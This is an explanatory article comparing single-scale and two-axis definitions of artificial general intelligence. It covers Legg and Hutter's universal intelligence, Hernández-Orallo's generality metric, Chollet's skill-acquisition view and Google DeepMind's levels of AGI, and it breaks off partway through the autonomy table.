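# Generality and performance as separate measures in defining artificial general intelligence

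## One scale or two: what the distinction means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on the exact test, largely because they measure different things. Some put every system on a single scale from weak to strong. Others measure performance and generality separately. Performance is how well a system does a given task, usually compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a set standard. The two are also commonly called depth and breadth. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than any person but can do almost nothing else, while a ten-year-old can do many different tasks, though not very well by adult standards.

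A well-known definition from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) combines performance and generality, describing intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) separates the two, treating the achievement of goals as skill at tasks and the wide range of environments as generality. The dispute is therefore mostly over whether one number can measure both.

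*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) lists eight senses of "generality" in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a model can do, the variety of data it can take in, and the capacity to learn any task through training. In schemes with two measures, the word usually means variety of tasks, though the computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo uses it for how reliably a system solves everything up to a given difficulty.

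### The ladder and the grid

The single scale is easiest to picture as a line. In *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, draws a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimp, a "village idiot" and Einstein near the left end, and extends it far to the right of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the same scale as a train journey in a 2015 TED talk, excerpted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). AI takes many years to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach a chimpanzee, and more again to reach the village idiot, but only a few moments after that to pass the physicist Ed Witten. "The train doesn't stop at humanville station," Bostrom said. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) assigns numbers to points on the scale (rats at 10, chimps at 30, average humans at 100, Einstein at 200), but warns in capitals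 that IQ does not work this way.

The ladder is attractive because it gives the question of when machines will pass us a single answer. If all minds sit on one line, a machine that starts below people and ends above them must cross the human mark at some moment. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject this picture but explain its logic well with the example of a hiker, who must pass the three-quarter mark to reach a summit, whatever the path. They also point out that describing intelligence as growing exponentially requires a vertical axis, which is the ladder.

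Some people still rank AI systems on a single scale. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken AI from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-schooler. An article in Lawfare lists this comparison first among his leaps of faith. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) takes a more statistical approach, estimating one "general intelligence trait" for each of 4,272 language models and ranking them by it.

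Chess programs are hard to place on the ladder. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, outplayed the best human at chess and could do nothing else. Writers who use the ladder call such systems "narrow AI" and place them below people. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that this is odd in the case of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who himself describes narrow AI as working at human level or better. Its low place on the ladder can only be due to its lack of breadth.

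A grid measures generality and performance on separate axes. Deep Blue ranks high on performance and very low on generality, and nobody has to decide how much its low generality should count against its high performance. Google DeepMind's 2023 levels of AGI take this form. However, a grid gives no single answer to when a system surpasses people, because it can surpass them at one task decades before it does at another.

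Some critics think even the idea of an overall level is a mistake. "There is no ladder of intelligence," writes Kevin Kelly in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), on his site The Technium. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has a measure that would rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the argument more carefully. Suppose someone lists every kind of task, gives each a weight, scores a system on all of them and combines the results into one number, perhaps with a penalty for hopeless failure at anything important. Another list with other weights, about as plausible, would give a very different number, and there is no non-arbitrary way to choose between them. However, they say the single number loses a lot of information to the extent that the different abilities correlate weakly, so it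 would lose little if the abilities rose and fell together.

### Universal intelligence: breadth and depth in one sum

Legg and Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, went on to turn their informal definition into mathematics, and the result is about as pure a ladder as one could ask for. They picture an agent that acts in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward, and its aim is to collect as much reward as it can. A chess match, a maze or a guessing game can all serve as an environment in this sense. The agent's universal intelligence is

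$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

where:

- $\pi$ is the agent.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed universal computer, the "reference machine". A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A long random string has high complexity.
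- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the total, a single real number.

Some weighting is unavoidable because $E$ is infinite, so its members cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests also rely on this principle. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, even though a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

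The formula captures breadth by summing over environments, so every environment in which the agent earns anything adds to the total. It captures depth through $V$, the agent's performance in each environment. Adding these terms makes breadth and depth interchangeable. If two environments are equally complex, an agent that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 in one gains exactly as much universal intelligence as an agent that goes from complete failure at 0 to 0.3 in the other. Someone who sees only $\Upsilon$ can't tell which improvement occurred.

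The weights also make performance in simple environments count far more than performance in complex ones. If the shortest program for an environment is 20 bits long, a perfect score there adds about one millionth to the total. A score of 0.001 in a 10-bit environment adds roughly the same. Deep Blue does badly because it earns high reward in chess, which is complex and so carries a tiny weight, but little reward elsewhere. Legg and Hutter compare it with a very basic learner, which ranks higher. This learner keeps a table of what it saw, what it did and what reward followed, then picks the action with the best record nine times in ten and a random one otherwise.

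It is less clear where people would fall on this scale. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score especially well against some learning algorithms, because so much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses. Even on this single scale, the question of when a machine passes humans has one answer in principle, but nobody can simply calculate it, because no program can compute $K$ in general.

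A deeper problem is that changing the reference machine changes the weights, which may also change the order of the agents. Legg and Hutter acknowledge this but expect the effect to be minor for capable agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that for any agent a computer can run, including one that does nothing, some choice of weights brings its score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Other weights reduce the score of AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises $\Upsilon$ on the original machine, almost to zero. The construction gives a huge weight to an environment where any departure from the favoured behaviour leads to zero reward forever.

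Leike and Hutter call the resulting scores "entirely subjective". They also say that reference machines like theirs are unnatural, so the proof does not rule out sensible rankings from a well-chosen machine. But nobody has a satisfactory account of which machines are natural, and an earlier attempt to find one failed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a motive for the formula. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues object that such a measure hides value judgements about which abilities are worth having.

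### Three tasks and no agreed weights

The same problem appears with three tasks and some arithmetic. Here are three invented systems, with scores out of 10:

| System | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Mean | Lowest score | Tasks at 5 or above | Tasks at 8 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

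A and B have the same mean score, but A is better at two tasks and B at the third, so ranking them requires deciding how much each task counts. If the third task has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest, A's weighted score is $9(1-w)$, while B's is 6 whatever the weights. A ranks higher if $w$ is below one third, and B ranks higher if it is above.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025) scores AI on ten cognitive domains worth 10% each. A system with 90% on processing speed and 0% on long-term memory storage earns 9 points from the two together, and so does a system with 90% on knowledge and 0% on speed. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) argues that these failures are not equivalent, because a system that cannot retain anything new from one session to the next lacks something that general intelligence requires.

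Some comparisons need no weights. One system *dominates* another when it is at least as good on every task and better on at least one. C dominates B, so no set of positive weights can put B ahead. But C does not dominate A, and A dominates no other system. Dominance therefore gives a *partial order*, which ranks only some pairs. A ladder needs a *total order*, in which any two systems either tie or one ranks above the other. Weighting the tasks produces a total order, but the choice of weights is open to dispute.

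Dominance is also the best reply to Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), uses the example of playing center field in baseball, which is multidimensional because it takes running, throwing, judging pitches and hitting. Every major-league center fielder is better at it than the blogger because they are better at each of those skills. A machine could be smarter than people in the same way. The post adds that if machine intelligence stays multidimensional, machines will overtake people gradually, in one ability after another. They would be dominant only once they had overtaken people in every ability.

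Dominance becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. At the extreme, Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments, because wherever two agents first act differently, some environment gives one of them full reward from then on and the other none. A comparison without weights therefore still depends on someone's choice of what to test, and leaving a task off the list amounts to giving it a weight of zero.

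Two more terms describe differences that a mean does not show. A system's *floor* is the level it reaches on all or nearly all tasks. A's floor is 0 and B's is 6. *Jaggedness* is how uneven a system's strengths and weaknesses are compared with those of people. A is very jagged if people score about 6 on all three tasks, but its profile looks quite ordinary if people also fail the third task completely. *A Definition of AGI* calls the models of 2025 "jagged", as they did well in domains that rely on knowledge but had severe deficits in long-term memory storage.

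### What a second measure has to prove

The last two columns of the table show that B is more general than A when the bar is at 5, but less general when it is at 8. This matters to anyone who designs a grid with generality and performance as its axes. Generality in this sense is the number of tasks on which performance clears a bar, so a system that improves at everything also becomes more general, and the generality axis depends partly on the performance axis. Can anyone define the two so that they are separate?

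Even if the definitions are sound, generality and performance may move together in real systems, in which case a single scale would work nearly as well as two. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) offers some evidence of this. It estimates eight capabilities for each of several AI systems and finds profiles of broadly the same shape at different heights, with language near the top and object permanence near the bottom in most of them. When profiles differ mainly in height, one system scores higher than another on nearly every capability, so most weightings would rank the systems in the same order. This does not show that people belong on the same scale, since the shape the AI systems share may be nothing like the human one. The two measures could therefore move together among AI systems but not between AI systems and people.

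It remains unclear whether either measure predicts danger better than a single scale does. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) argues that views of intelligence shape views of risk. Researchers who see intelligence as one universal capacity treat superintelligence as the main threat and look for a unified solution, while those who see many separate capacities expect different threats in different domains. The invented systems A and B show why the choice could matter. If task 1 is breaking into computer networks, A is the more dangerous system, but its mean of 6 doesn't reflect that. If some harm requires all three skills at once, A can't cause it because it scores zero on one of them, and B may be more dangerous despite having no outstanding ability.

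## Hernández-Orallo's metric: success plotted against difficulty

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe, Cheke and colleagues, 2021) separates generality from performance by sorting problems by difficulty instead of by subject. A system is general if it solves everything up to some level of difficulty and only then starts to fail. Its capability depends on how high that level is. A child who can do every sum up to long division and nothing harder is fully general at arithmetic but not very capable. A student who gets half of the easy problems and half of the hard ones right may be more capable but is much less general.

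Generality in this sense differs from breadth, so a chess program can have a great deal of generality but almost no breadth.

### The g factor describes a group

Early in the twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test usually did well on others, even when the tests seemed unrelated. He attributed this to a single underlying factor, which psychologists call *g*, for general. Researchers estimate it with factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden variables behind the correlations in many people's scores on many tests.

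*g* describes the whole group whose scores are in the table. A strong *g* means that scores in the group tend to rise and fall together, but you can't infer from it how general any one person is, and the group may still include a few extreme specialists. The problem is worse for software, which has no natural population. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that if someone adds many copies of one odd program to the table, the other programs become the outliers. *g* can also change without such additions. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that the share of variance *g* explains across AI models fell from 92% to 77% as average scores rose.

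Chollet doubts that *g* is general in any absolute sense, since intelligence tests only contain tasks that people can do. A set of athletic tests would also produce a general factor, physical fitness, but even the fittest person couldn't function on the surface of Venus.

How much an agent's scores vary from task to task is an unreliable measure of its generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show this with two invented agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. One is reliable on everything easy but fails two hard tasks completely. The other scores something on every task but fails every problem in one of four subject areas, including the easy ones. Its scores are steadier only because those problems are scattered across the tasks, so it would wrongly appear more general by this measure.

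### A first attempt in 2018

Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, illustrate the idea with a pocket calculator. A calculator that could multiply only even numbers would not seem very general, but an ordinary one does seem general at multiplication, because it fails only when the numbers have too many digits for it to handle.

Their starting point was item response theory, which test designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers from the same table of results. In its two-parameter version, the chance that an agent answers a question correctly is

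$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ is the agent's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$ is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An agent whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. Each question has two numbers here but each agent has only one, so Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo added a second number for agents:

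$$\gamma = \frac{1}{\sum_h \sigma_h^2}$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the agent's results on problems of difficulty $h$. An agent that always succeeds up to some difficulty and always fails above it has no variance at any level, so its generality is infinite.

Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues tested the metric on about 40 learning methods that had played Atari games and on the 23 programs entered in a 2015 video game competition, using the steepness of each program's success curve as a stand-in for the formula. Ability had almost no correlation with generality (−0.16 for Atari and −0.03 for the competition). When they ignored difficulty and measured only how even each program's scores were, the correlations with ability were −0.68 and −0.84. The better programs therefore had more uneven scores, but the unevenness mostly followed difficulty, which the researchers took as reassurance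 that progress had not come from specialising.

The 2018 version has two weaknesses. First, it estimates difficulty from the results of the programs under test, so adding a program can change every program's score. This method also produced some odd rankings. Tennis, for example, ranked as the hardest Atari game even though weaker programs tended to do better at it, possibly because a player who never serves avoids heavy losses. Second, the formula measures how consistent a program is at each level of difficulty, but not whether it succeeds on the easier problems. A program that failed every easy problem and solved every hard one would also have zero variance at every level, and therefore infinite generality.

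### The formulas

The 2021 paper starts from a measure of difficulty, which can come from the problems themselves, such as the number of items to remember. It then plots the agent's success rate at each difficulty and calls the result an agent characteristic curve. The curve is an old tool: *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), which uses it to test language models, traces it to work on human testing from 1975. Two numbers summarise it, capability and generality:

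$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh \qquad M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2} \qquad \Gamma = \frac{1}{S}$$

where:

- $\psi(h)$ is the agent's success rate on problems of difficulty $h$, between 0 and 1.
- $\Psi$ is capability, the area under the curve. It has the same units as difficulty.
- $M$ is the first moment, which counts each success in proportion to its difficulty.
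- $S$ is the spread.
- $\Gamma$ is generality.

The formula for $S$ comes from comparing the agent's curve with a perfect step. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty $c$ and nothing beyond has $\Psi = c$ and $M = c^2/2$, so $2M$ equals $\Psi^2$ and the spread $S$ is zero. Moving some of the agent's success from easier problems to harder ones keeps the area $\Psi$ the same but raises $M$, which makes $S$ larger.

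$\Psi$ and $S$ can also be read more intuitively as the average and standard deviation of an agent's limit. This reading assumes that the limit varies from one problem to the next and that the agent solves a problem whenever its limit at that moment is above the problem's difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prove this for normally distributed limits, and the same algebra works for any curve that never rises with difficulty.

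These definitions separate generality from performance, which a count of tasks on which a system scores above a threshold could not do. If a system improves so that its whole curve moves $k$ units to the right, and it fully succeeds on the problems in the gap this leaves at the easy end, its capability rises by $k$ and its spread stays the same.

A single scale of capability would rank systems correctly if all of them were perfectly general. A perfectly general system that solves one problem also solves every easier one, so the more capable of two such systems solves everything the other does. The less general the systems are, the less a ranking by capability reveals about which problems each can solve.

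### Three agents with the same capability

Take problems with difficulties from 0 to 10, and three agents that all have a capability of 5:

| Agent | What it solves | $\Psi$ | $M$ | $S$ | $\Gamma$ | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | Everything up to 5, nothing harder | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | 1 |
| Flat | Half of the problems at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 | 0 |
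| Upside-down | Everything above 5, nothing easier | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

On a test with equally many problems at each difficulty, all three would score 50%.

The last column is a rescaled version, $\gamma$, which the paper uses to compare tests with different difficulty scales. If the hardest problem has difficulty $q$, a flat agent of capability $\Psi$ has $S^2 = \Psi(q-\Psi)$, and an upside-down agent has twice that, the largest value possible. Here these are 25 and 50. The rescaling subtracts the flat agent's value from $S^2$ and divides by the difference between the two agents' values. This gives −1 for the step agent, 0 for the flat agent and 1 for the upside-down agent. It then takes a square root and reverses the sign.

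As printed, the formula takes the square root of a negative number whenever an agent is more general than the flat agent. The published range from −1 to +1 makes sense only if one takes the square root of the absolute value and keeps the original sign. By that rule, an agent whose success declines steadily from 100% at difficulty 0 to 0% at difficulty 10 has a capability of 5, a spread of 2.89 and a normalised generality of about 0.82.

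After the rescaling, generality is no longer fully independent of capability, because the values it is compared against depend on $\Psi$. Normalised generality is also undefined for an agent that solves everything on the test, because the formula then divides zero by zero.

Small changes to the formula can also defeat its purpose. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) recommend the reciprocal of spread as a measure of generality for language models and credit it to the 2021 paper. But they measure spread around the average difficulty of the problems solved, not as the distance from a perfect step. Under their version, the step agent, which solves only the easy half of the problems, has the same spread (about 3.2) as the upside-down agent, which solves only the hard half. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 10 is rated less general than one that stops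 at 5. Earlier in the paper, they also define generality as average performance over all tasks, the kind of average they later reject as a way of telling agents apart.

### People, monkeys, rats and programs

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the 2021 formulas to thirteen sets of results. These are the ones in which difficulty came from the problems themselves:

| Experiment | Subjects | Difficulty | Mean normalised generality | Correlation with capability |
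|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | Features of the maze | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Letter series | 48 people | Complexity of the series | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Letter series | 48 people and 12 programs | Complexity of the series | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| Object recognition | People, macaques and 6 neural networks | Distortion of the image | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Odour memory | 10 rats | Number of odours | 0.28 | 0.16 |
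| Flower classification | 419 programs | Neighbours of another species | 0.75 | −0.32 |
| Flower classification | 419 programs | Depth in a decision tree | 0.84 | 0.11 |

In the maze test, each person looked for the route through a lattice that collected the most yellow dots. There were 23 mazes, with difficulties from 8.88 to 19.41. According to the notes Hernández-Orallo published with the code, 530 people took part, and the analysis covers the 496 who gave demographic details. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03, so knowing how capable someone was at mazes gave almost no information about how general they were. About 13% had negative generality, meaning they did worse on the easier mazes, perhaps because they relied on a strategy that suited only some layouts, such as staying near the middle. In a factor analysis of the results, no single factor explained more than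 about 12% of the variance. Even so, some individuals were very general, which *g* could not have shown.

The letter series come from intelligence testing. People had to continue 20 of them and fill a gap in the other 15. The difficulty measure, Levin's Kt, is a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. Although purely computational, it predicted fairly well which series people would find hard. Among the 48 people, those with higher capability also tended to be more general, with a correlation of 0.36.

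Two of the programs are the clearest example of capability without generality. They looked for arithmetic progressions in the letters and reached capabilities between 11 and 12, but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series that contained such progressions but failed on simple series that followed other patterns. One of these programs was more capable than a particular human subject but less general. MagicHaskeller, a system that learns programs from examples and was not designed for letter series, scored in the middle of the human range on both measures.

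For object recognition, the researchers reused data from an earlier study by Rajalingham and colleagues. Each subject saw a distorted picture for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it had shown. People came first on both capability and generality, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.92. However, the correlation is based on only eight points (people, macaques and six networks), with the results of 1,472 people pooled into a single point, and it covers a narrow range of difficulties. The researchers warn that the set-up may have caused the correlation. A firmer finding is that people and macaques always scored above 60% on the easiest images (guessing gives 50%), and none of the networks did.

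The rats had to tell a new smell from one they had met before, with up to 72 smells to remember. Researchers often score this task by counting correct answers in a row from the start, which assumes that a rat has a fixed memory span and fails beyond it. But most of the rats' curves were nearly flat. They made mistakes well before any such limit and kept succeeding well after it, so a fixed span describes them badly.

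On a separate test built to compare people with simple learning programs, the two groups had similar capability, but the programs were more general than the people.

### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman also proposed that *g* is stronger among less able people than among more able ones, which psychologists still debate. In Hernández-Orallo's terms, this law of diminishing returns predicts that generality falls as capability rises, so the two should be negatively correlated. Ten of the thirteen correlations were positive, though mostly small, and only the −0.32 for flowers was clearly negative. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the law.

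Hard problems usually take more resources to solve, so in theory an agent with limited resources solves the most problems by covering the easy ones first, which makes it general. This argument assumes that all problems are equally common and equally rewarding. If a few hard problems are far more rewarding than the rest, specialising could still work better.

The results are stronger evidence against the restated law than against the original, which concerns correlations between tests within a group. *g* could still be weaker among able people even if every number in the paper is right. The row for the 2015 computer chess championship looks wrong. It gives 0.41 and 0.32, the same values as the row for the letter series, but the paper elsewhere describes that championship as having higher average generality than the 2005 one, which scored 0.73. This is probably a copying error, and it has little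 effect on the overall pattern.

### Choosing what counts as difficult

The method's results depend heavily on how difficulty is measured. In the flower experiment, 419 programs sorted 150 irises into three species by the length and width of their petals and sepals. Under one measure, a flower was difficult if many of the ten flowers most similar to it belonged to other species. Under another, its difficulty was the number of questions a decision tree needed to classify it. For the same flowers and programs, switching measures changed the correlation between capability and generality from −0.32 to 0.11. The most capable program changed from a neural network to a linear discriminant, a much simpler method, and the most general program changed too.

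Some of the other experiments had no independent measure of difficulty, so the researchers derived one from the scores of the agents or of a reference group. This can inflate generality. Where they turned a game score into a series of thresholds, such as beating 20% of players and then 80%, anyone who passed the high threshold had automatically passed the low one, so some of the step shape came from the conversion. Excluding the doubtful chess row, the experiments with derived difficulty all had mean generality of 0.73 or more, while most of the others were well below that.

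A test that is too easy can also overstate generality. A system that solves every problem on it has zero spread and so counts as perfectly general, even though harder problems might have exposed gaps. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues recommend tests that range from problems every agent can solve to problems none can, which means adding harder problems as systems improve.

When a test covers both people and machines, it is not obvious how to measure difficulty. Chollet lists multiplying ten-digit numbers among the tasks human minds are badly suited to, yet a very short program can do it. If difficulty means the length of the shortest program that solves a task, people fail at something easy and look less general. If it means how many people fail, a calculator looks like a specialist that solves hard problems but fails trivial ones.

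### General at mazes and nothing else

The formulas measure reliability only on the problems in the test, so a person could have perfect generality in the maze experiment and be unable to read. Chess programs are the standard example of narrow AI, yet the twelve entrants in the 2005 computer chess championship had a mean generality of 0.73, higher than people had on mazes or letter series. When difficulty is measured by the opponent's final score, a program can get high generality just by beating weaker opponents and losing to stronger ones, as these programs tended to do.

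Generality across difficulty comes closer to measuring breadth when the test mixes subjects. Suppose half the problems at every difficulty from 0 to 10 are about chess and half are about cooking. A program that solves all of the chess problems and none of the cooking problems succeeds half the time at each level, like the flat agent, so its spread is 5 and its normalised generality is 0. On chess alone, its spread would be zero. An agent that solves all the problems in both subjects up to difficulty 5, and none above it, is the step agent, which has the same capability as the chess program but perfect generality. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have this use in mind when they say an agent is fully general only if it covers all tasks up to an equivalent difficulty.

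But mixing subjects revives the dispute over how to weight them. If nine tenths of the problems are about chess, the chess program's spread falls from 5 to 3 and $\Gamma$ rises from 0.2 to 0.33, though the program has not changed. Its normalised generality stays at 0. Someone also has to decide which chess problem is as difficult as which recipe. If the scale rates every cooking problem as harder than every chess problem, the program solves everything up to a certain difficulty and nothing beyond it, so it scores as perfectly general again. The 2021 paper mentions the hope of a universal measure of difficulty but does not supply one.

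Hernández-Orallo has since used "generality" to mean breadth too. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote for the European Commission's research centre, plots success against difficulty separately in four cognitive domains. It uses later scales from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*. It defines a model's level in each domain as the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, then combines the four levels into one measure of generality. That measure does not include the steepness of the curves, which alone defined generality in 2021.

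### Chollet's alternative: learning new skills

Chollet objects to measuring skill at all, whether by breadth or by difficulty, because developers can reach any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying enough training data. His example is a lookup table that finds the stored situation most similar to the current one and repeats the action that worked. With enough stored examples, it could play any video game well, but it would be no better at anything it had not seen. Its curve on a given game could be a perfect step, which would mean infinite generality under the 2021 formula.

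He therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew at the start, how much experience it had and how far the new tasks differed from that experience. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

To measure how far practice falls short of preparing a system for a task, he uses Kolmogorov complexity:

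$$GD = \frac{K(s \mid t)}{K(s)}$$

Here $t$ is the shortest program that performs as well as possible in training, $s$ is the shortest program that performs well enough in the real test, and $K(s \mid t)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns $t$ into $s$. A value near 0 means the training solution is almost enough for the real test, while a value near 1 means it hardly helps.

Chollet reserves the word "generality" for the ability to handle entirely new tasks across the whole range of human experience. He calls coping with new examples of a familiar task, such as new photographs of cats and dogs, "robustness", and coping with unforeseen situations across one broad field, such as driving, "flexibility". He also deliberately ties generality to human tasks. This conflicts with Hernández-Orallo's earlier proposal for a "universal psychometrics" of people, animals and machines, because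 Chollet thinks an absolute scale makes no sense and any measure has to start from a chosen range of tasks.

If one system needed a thousand times as much practice as another to reach the same curve, the two would be equally general by Hernández-Orallo's measure but very different by Chollet's. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues say their formulas could also cover learning, if the tasks tested how well a system picks up something new and difficulty reflected how much practice and help it received. But skills build on one another. An animal has to recognise food before it can learn to find it, for example, so a network showing which skills depend on which would have to replace the single scale from easy to hard. They expect this to take years of research, and their 2021 experiments tested only skills that the subjects already had.

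## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, 2023

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI treat generality as breadth, which includes the ability to learn new skills. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024) wrote *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* in September 2023 and revised it two years later. Its table has a row for each level of performance and two columns, Narrow and General. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier combined breadth and depth into a single sum in his measure of universal intelligence.

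### Nine definitions and six principles

Morris and colleagues started from nine earlier definitions and found three unsuitable as tests. The Turing test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation, but people are easy to fool, and language models already pass some versions. The philosopher John Searle's "strong AI" requires a machine to have a mind, and nobody agrees on how to check for one. Mark Gubrud, who first used the term AGI in 1997, wanted systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed. Modern language models do well without learning the way brains do, so Morris and colleagues saw no need for that condition.

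Five more definitions concern what a system can do. Legg and Ben Goertzel described AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can, without specifying the tasks or the people. Murray Shanahan required it to learn as broad a range of tasks as a human can. Gary Marcus required flexibility and reliability, and proposed five tests, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by its ability to outperform people at "most economically valuable work". That suggests a way to measure performance, but it may miss skills with no clear price, and a system might have to be in use before anyone could measure its value. Mustafa Suleyman proposed testing whether a system could turn $100,000 into $1 million within months. Morris and colleagues liked the test's realism but worried that a system aiming only for profit might pursue it in harmful ways.

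The ninth definition, from Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, influenced the table most. They argued in 2023 that the best chatbots already were AGI because they could discuss almost anything and attempt a huge range of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that a measure of performance is needed as well as generality. For example, a model that writes code but often gets it wrong is general but does not perform well enough.

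From this they drew six principles for any definition of AGI:

1. Judge a system by its capabilities and ignore the processes behind them. An AGI need not be conscious or think as people do.
2. Measure both generality and performance.
3. Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive abilities include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help.
4. Count what a system could do, even if law or custom keeps anyone from deploying it.
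5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, including ones that are hard to score automatically.
6. Define stages on the way to AGI, as the car industry does for self-driving, instead of a single finish line.

### The table

| Level | Performance required | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks |
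| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU and other simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models on some tasks | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
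| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; this cell is artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's written English is compared with that of fluent, literate people. Level 4 was originally called "Virtuoso", and older reprints, such as the one in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), still use that name. The 2025 revision renamed it "Exceptional" but kept the cut-off at the 99th percentile.

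A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, even if it does better on some. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 to be Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right, so they rated these models Emerging AGI. The best language models also appear in the Narrow column as Competent systems "for a subset of tasks". The same model can therefore count as general at the Emerging level and narrow at the Competent level.

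Level 0 doesn't really measure performance. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, but it ranks below SHRDLU because it does not count as AI. Level 5 involves generality as well as performance. Morris and colleagues suggest that a superhuman system might do things no person can, such as communicate with animals, which would widen its range of tasks.

Two of the principles also conflict, because judging a system by its potential may give it a higher level than testing it under realistic conditions. DALL-E 2 is Expert in theory because it draws better than most people, though it used to give hands the wrong number of fingers. Morris and colleagues say it may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that produce its best images.

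### Autonomy and risk

Morris and colleagues treat autonomy, meaning how far a system acts without human direction, as a separate choice. Better systems make more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less of it. A learner driver, for example, may need an ordinary car even after self-driving cars are common. Their six levels of autonomy are:

| Autonomy | Division of labour | AI levels that make it likely | Example risks |
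|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | A person does everything | None needed | Those that exist already |
| 1: Tool | A person controls the task and automates small parts | Competent Narrow | Loss of skills, disrupted industries |
| 2: Consultant | AI does substantial work when asked | Expert Narrow or Emerging AGI | Over-trust, radicalisation, targeted manipulation |
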